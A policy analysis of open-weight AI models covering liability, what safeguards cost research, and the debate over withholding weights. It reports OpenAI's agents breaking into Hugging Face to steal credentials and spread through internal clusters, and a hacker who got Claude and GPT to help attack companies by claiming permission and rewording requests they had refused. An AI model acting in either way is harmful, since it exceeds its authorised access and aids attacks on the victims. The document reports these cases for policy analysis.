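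| Application developer | Obey use restrictions and display the model's name where the licence requires it | EU: no nudification apps, and further duties for high-risk systems from December 2027. China: rules for public AI services |
| Social network | None | US: remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown |
| User | Obey use restrictions | Criminal law, including the US ban on publishing intimate deepfakes without consent |

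Adapters have few legal duties, even though some of them remove safeguards. A person who uploads a model with its refusals removed may break a licence or a hub's rules, but often has no specific duty under these AI laws.

### Who pays when a stranger modifies a model?

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker is responsible, but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The victims might then seek compensation from the toolmaker, the model's developer or whoever hosted the files.

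The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. A company that fine-tunes Llama into a defective medical app could therefore be liable for a patient's injuries.

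The directive would do less about deliberate misuse. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may protect a hobbyist who posts an altered model. Moonshot publishes weights as part of a business, so it would find that exclusion harder to use, but it could argue that the defect appeared only when someone else removed the safeguards. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury and damage to personal property, so a hacked bank would have to sue under other laws. The Commission withdrew a separate AI liability proposal in 2025.

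In the United States, a victim would usually have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts often find that a stranger's deliberate crime breaks this causal link, unless the developer could have foreseen it. OpenAI's warning that attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss might help a victim show that the company foresaw the danger, while its worst-case tests might help OpenAI show that it took care.

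The developer could also argue that the attacker would have done the same damage with another open model. This applies the marginal-risk argument to one crime instead of a whole release. The argument would be hard to disprove if several similar models were available, but much weaker if the developer's model were clearly better at hacking than anything else people could download.

A licence does little to settle who is liable when a model causes harm. MIT and Apache 2.0 both disclaim liability, which may protect a developer from claims by a company that downloaded its model, but the customers of a bank that uses the model never accepted those terms.

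## What do safeguards cost open research and innovation?

Most people who download an open-weight model mean no harm, but nearly every measure against misuse makes some ordinary work slower, more expensive or impossible. How much this matters depends on what people gain from having the weights and whether they could get it another way.

### What people get from open weights

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal calculations represent, and they can learn little from a service that returns only text. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder. When a model reads a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, x. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a large stock of fixed patterns:

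x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern, and each f measures how strong that pattern is. Training rewards an accurate copy of x and penalises the use of many patterns at once, so almost every f is zero for any one token. Researchers look at which texts make a particular f large. They can also add or remove its pattern while the model runs to see how the answers change.

Google DeepMind published a set of these autoencoders, Gemma Scope, for its open-weight Gemma 2 models in 2024. François and colleagues predict that such releases will benefit safety research in the long term. They also give the example of comparing content filters. A standard method uses the probability a filter assigns to each message, which some closed services don't reveal.

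Research on safeguards has depended heavily on open weights. Qi and colleagues could rerun the attacks on TAR, a tamper-resistance method, because its developers had published the protected model. Otherwise, the developers' early claims might have stood for much longer. Researchers can do some of this work through a company's fine-tuning service, but the company decides which experiments to allow.

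Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of closed models regularly retire them, which prevents other scientists from repeating experiments. Safety filters can also obstruct research. One group needed a model without filters to simulate how people behave, including their toxic speech. Some studies need more than the weights. For example, researchers who want to know whether a model amplifies the biases in its training data also need that data.

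Open models can also protect privacy, because a hospital or bank can run one on its own machines without sending its records to anyone. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing. Some systems use both open and closed models. PAPILLON, for example, uses a local open model to write queries for a closed one without passing on private data.

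Open weights also help people whose languages attract little commercial investment. Bengio and colleagues note that people fine-tune open models for minority languages, among other uses. Kapoor and colleagues cite Typhoon, among other language projects. Its developers adapted a model with 7 billion weights from the French company Mistral and reported that the result matched GPT-3.5 in Thai.

These projects are affordable because someone else has paid for pretraining. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of chip time, which Kapoor and colleagues estimate cost about $6 million. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

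The effect on competition is less certain. A start-up that can choose among several open models depends less on any one supplier, and customising them may keep thousands of products from sharing the same faults. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models do much to reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power. They add that developers of open models generally don't see the user feedback that helps developers of closed models improve theirs.

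Nobody has reliably measured how much safeguards hold back open research and innovation. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, so they turned to related fields. One study projected that open-source software would contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023. Neither figure measures the economic value of open-weight models, because the first is about ordinary software and the second only counts projects.

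### Hugging Face's investigation

The best-documented case of open weights helping a defender began when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face published its own account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, five days before OpenAI revealed that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026).

The agents uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's data processing. This let them run code on one of the company's machines and, from there, collect credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Monitoring software that uses a language model to sort warnings flagged the intrusion.

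Staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they included real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face did not name the providers, but DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

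The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on the company's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the days they would normally have expected.

Others have credited GLM-5.2 with more than Hugging Face did. AsiaOne's headline, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), gives it a part in stopping the attack, and NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says it helped to "contain the intrusion". In Hugging Face's account, GLM-5.2 analysed the log, and the company removed the intruder by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

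A closed provider could solve part of the problem by giving vetted security teams a version that refuses less. But the logs referred to working credentials, and running the model locally kept that data on Hugging Face's own systems. A small company might have struggled to do the same. One reader asked below the post whether a firm without expensive chips could analyse such an attack, and another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers could run GLM-5.2.

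A few weeks earlier, Uren had described an attacker who got much more help from closed models. A young man in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to help hack at least 14 companies, telling the models he had permission to test their security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and carried on.

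The two cases involved different requests and probably different versions of the safeguards, so they are not a fair test of either company. But they show how hard it is for a provider to tell an attacker from a defender when both send the same kind of text.

### The price of each measure

Researchers have measured some of the drawbacks of safeguards, mostly as changes in test scores. The harm to people who never get to start a project is much harder to measure.

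| Measure | Who bears the cost | What researchers have measured | What remains a matter of argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Biologists and doctors | Hazard-related biology scores fell from 43% to about 35%, with little change in general ability | How much useful research this prevents |
| Tamper resistance | Everyone who uses or adapts the model | With TAR, general knowledge fell from 67% to 55% | Whether a stronger method would cost less |
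| Staged release | Outside researchers and small firms | The length of delays: two weeks for GLM-5.3, nine months for GPT-2 | What people would have done with the time |
| Licences that restrict use | Cautious companies | Such licences gained share of downloads | How many users they drove away |
| Review before upload | People who share modified models | No trial of a large hub | How much shared work would slow down |
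| Identity checks | Students, independent researchers and anyone who needs anonymity | No good measurement | How many people would give up |
| Legal compliance | Small developers | No good measurement | Whether it would reduce competition |

General test scores understate how much filtering training data can reduce a model's usefulness to specialists. A model that loses its knowledge of virology may be useless to a vaccine researcher, even though its average score across ordinary school subjects hardly changes. Researchers can restore some of that knowledge by giving the model the relevant papers, but attackers can do the same.

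Staged release is a bigger drawback in a fast-moving field. If a model is three months behind the best closed ones when its developer finishes it, six months of staging would leave outsiders with weights that are nine months behind. That might not matter to a historian who uses the model to transcribe letters, but a researcher looking for flaws in current systems would be studying a model that most companies had already replaced.

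Critics of restrictive licences argue that people will choose another model rather than work out unfamiliar terms. This probably happens in some companies, but models with restrictive licences have been gaining share of downloads. That growth doesn't show that users like the restrictions, since they may have wanted a particular model, such as Llama, and accepted its licence to get it.

Reviewing uploads before publication would require a large staff. François and colleagues report that Hugging Face had 160,000 generative AI model repositories in January 2023 and 1.57 million in November 2024, an average increase of about 2,100 a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the new repositories would occupy more than 60 full-time reviewers. Reviewing every upload would also delay people who had only fixed a mistake in a file.

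Identity checks can keep dangerous weights from some people without denying them to everyone. Özcan and colleagues compare these checks to the rules of dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to medical data. The comparison fits a university laboratory better than an independent programmer with no institution to vouch for them. Identity checks also give the developer a list of the people studying its model's faults, and a developer that dislikes criticism could refuse some of them access. Özcan and colleagues add that someone has to pay to run and monitor such a system indefinitely.

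Fixed costs burden small developers most. If a worst-case test cost $1 million, it would add about 17% to the $6 million computing bill for a project on the scale of Llama 2, but only 0.5% to the cost of a $200 million project. Exempting less capable models would spare most small developers, but not one that found a cheap way to train a very capable model.

Developers of open models might be unable to meet some legal duties. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a 2023 post about a policy brief from Stanford and its collaborators, argues that two proposed duties would amount to a ban on open models: ensuring that AI-generated content can be traced to its source, and accepting liability for harm from downstream uses of a model. A developer can't guarantee that a watermark will survive in other people's copies, or control how many people use those copies or for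 what. The post recommends acting against downstream services instead, such as sites that distribute abusive images. No country has tested the prediction that these duties would amount to a ban.

### From monitoring to a partial exemption

In July 2024, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications published the US government's main review of open-weight models (NTIA, 2024). It recommended that the government monitor risks but not restrict the weights of models then available, because it found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions. It also recommended that the government keep the option of restricting future models if their risks clearly outweighed their benefits.

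This approach avoids giving up real benefits to prevent a harm that may never come. Its weakness, as NTIA acknowledged, is that the evidence to justify a restriction might arise only after models with the dangerous ability exist. Nobody can recall a model once it is public. Closed models can provide some warning, since they have usually reached a new level of hacking ability several months before open ones. The government would have to recognise the danger and act within those months.

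American policy has since become stricter for closed models than for open ones. On 4 August 2026 the White House showed companies its framework for testing advanced models before release. The next day, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, and developers submit them voluntarily. The government could still include an open model if its abilities improved sharply.

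The exemption makes sense while American open models are well behind, because it is reasonable for limited staff to test the most capable models first. It makes less sense as the gap closes. Testing before release matters most for open models, because a company can withdraw a closed model that later fails a test but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. The government has tested Chinese open models separately, and as of mid-October it had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou.

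### The case for openness

Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights spread power over how models behave. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will discuss, and everyone who builds on the model must accept that decision. With an open model, a poison control centre or a Thai school can make its own choice. They want evidence of added risk for each threat before governments give up these benefits, but they don't conclude that every model should be open.

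Mozilla and the other participants in the second Columbia meeting argued that openness improves safety, because more people can look for flaws and a company that runs its own copy decides when to update it. François and colleagues quote CISA, America's cybersecurity agency, on an older argument about hacking tools. CISA described a general consensus among security experts that publishing such tools helps defenders more than it harms them, partly because attackers often get the tools anyway.

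Two industry campaigns made this case in the week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted, mainly argues that closed models can also fail or suffer break-ins, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure" (quoted in Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The letter also defends distillation as a normal way to improve models.

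Nvidia then launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which now lists more than 120 partners, including Mozilla, Hugging Face and Microsoft. The Alliance wants governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and to avoid blanket restrictions. It accepts that people can misuse open models and calls for strong safeguards, rules against malicious use and rigorous evaluation. It doesn't say what should happen if an evaluation shows that a model is too dangerous to publish.

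### The case for holding some weights back

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI thought open release was right for most models but might be too risky for some highly capable ones. They asked whether society could get many of the benefits of open release without releasing those models' weights. Developers could instead give researchers and auditors special access, pay outsiders to find faults, let the public help decide how a model should behave, and share the profits.

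These substitutes work better in some cases than in others. Special access could support a lot of safety research, and a fine-tuning service could help people adapt a model to a small language if the price were low enough. Neither would have let Hugging Face keep its credentials on its own machines. Sharing profits also doesn't give customers another supplier.

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered access, in which most models would remain open and those above a safety threshold would go only to verified researchers or into controlled environments where people can experiment without handling the weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the same group (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) argues that supporters of openness have a reason to agree, because one serious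 misuse could turn the public against open models altogether.

Z.ai and Concordia's framework would likewise suspend the release of weights that crossed a limit for cyber or biological risk. Supporters of withholding weights with strong cyber capabilities can argue that most defenders can get what they need from a monitored service, and that publishing the weights would give every attacker a copy without safeguards. This argument is unpersuasive if the provider is slow to give defenders access or refuses their work, as happened to Hugging Face.

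In a statement on 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied the common claim that he wants a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He instead wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with exemptions for less capable ones. China would have to take part for this to work.

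Amodei and the Alliance both want evaluation, but they disagree over who can stop a release. Mandatory testing would presumably give that power to a government, while the Alliance's proposals could leave it with the developer.

### Who stands to gain

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business can help predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models. Many of the Alliance's other members rent out computers, host open models or sell security software. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both preparing to sell shares to the public, sell access to closed models, and cheap open models could reduce their profits. The White House adviser David Sacks, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government "to eliminate their open source competition".

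OpenAI is a partial exception because it signed the letter, but it has also published open models of its own and gave up little by signing. Anthropic did not sign, and mandatory testing could help it by delaying its competitors, although Amodei says protecting the company has never been the aim.

Academics have interests too, since many depend on free model weights for their research. Kapoor and colleagues' paper had 25 authors, including employees of Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla's AI company. These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, but they are a good reason to rely more on measurements than on who endorses a position.

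### Is one developer's restraint pointless?

One company's caution may achieve little if another publishes a similar model. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons and released it only as a closed model with extra protections. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on a combined measure of general ability. That measure didn't test weapons knowledge, so the score doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba also released models comparable to gpt-oss within weeks of its launch, without presenting similar worst-case tests.

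The gap between closed and open models gives a rough measure of what withholding weights achieves. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all withhold the weights of their best models, while others publish theirs. AISI found in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, so withholding the closed models' weights kept unrestricted copies of that ability from the public for about that long. The gap might be longer if rivals could not train on closed models' answers, a practice called distillation. Amodei says it has helped bring Chinese developers within a few months of the frontier, and Anthropic introduced new protections against it in October.

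The leading open developer can also delay the spread of harmful abilities by withholding a model. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about ten weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. If K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match GLM-5.3 at building attacks, withholding GLM-5.3 could have delayed the spread of that ability by about ten weeks.

Restraint by one developer therefore has some benefit, but only a temporary one. Ten weeks is enough time to fix many software flaws but far too little to prepare for a new virus, which is one reason Amodei wants testing to cover every country. Restraint might also persuade other developers to test more carefully, though the releases that Paskov and colleagues reviewed up to April 2026 showed little sign of this.

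### Does openness help defenders more than attackers?

In cybersecurity, defenders have some natural advantages. They can use a model to check their private code before releasing it, and a company that does this for all its new software could become steadily harder to hack. Kapoor and colleagues note that defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do, and can use a model there to monitor for signs of an attack. Open weights make these uses available to companies that no closed provider has put on its list of trusted partners.

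Old software is a bigger problem because finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Suppose a maintainer uses an open model to find a flaw on the day the model comes out. The fix takes 60 days, and users take another 30 to install it. An attacker who finds the flaw on day 10 has 80 days to use it. If the maintainer had used the model privately for 90 days before the release, the attacker would have had no time to use the flaw. Publishing the weights ends the protection that early access gives users. But delaying the release by 90 days wouldn't help a maintainer who didn't get early access.

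CISA's argument about hacking tools also depends on who can use them. Older tools mostly helped people who already understood computer security, and many of those people worked in defence. The hacker in Addis Ababa gave vague instructions and let the model find the weaknesses and write the code. Models like this could add many more attackers than defenders, because anyone can use one to attack a company's website, but only the company can fix the site.

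Biology looks worse for defenders. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. This argument depends on how much a model would help with laboratory work, which tests have not settled. Amodei presents the imbalance as a concern to test before release. The industry letter's opposite claim, that broad access helps defenders, needs testing just as much.

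The evidence already suggests that open models help attackers who make sexual images of real people more than they help defenders. A woman shown in such an image gains nothing from being able to download the model that made it. Kapoor and colleagues thought that model hubs could act against models built for this purpose, which would barely affect researchers and ordinary users.
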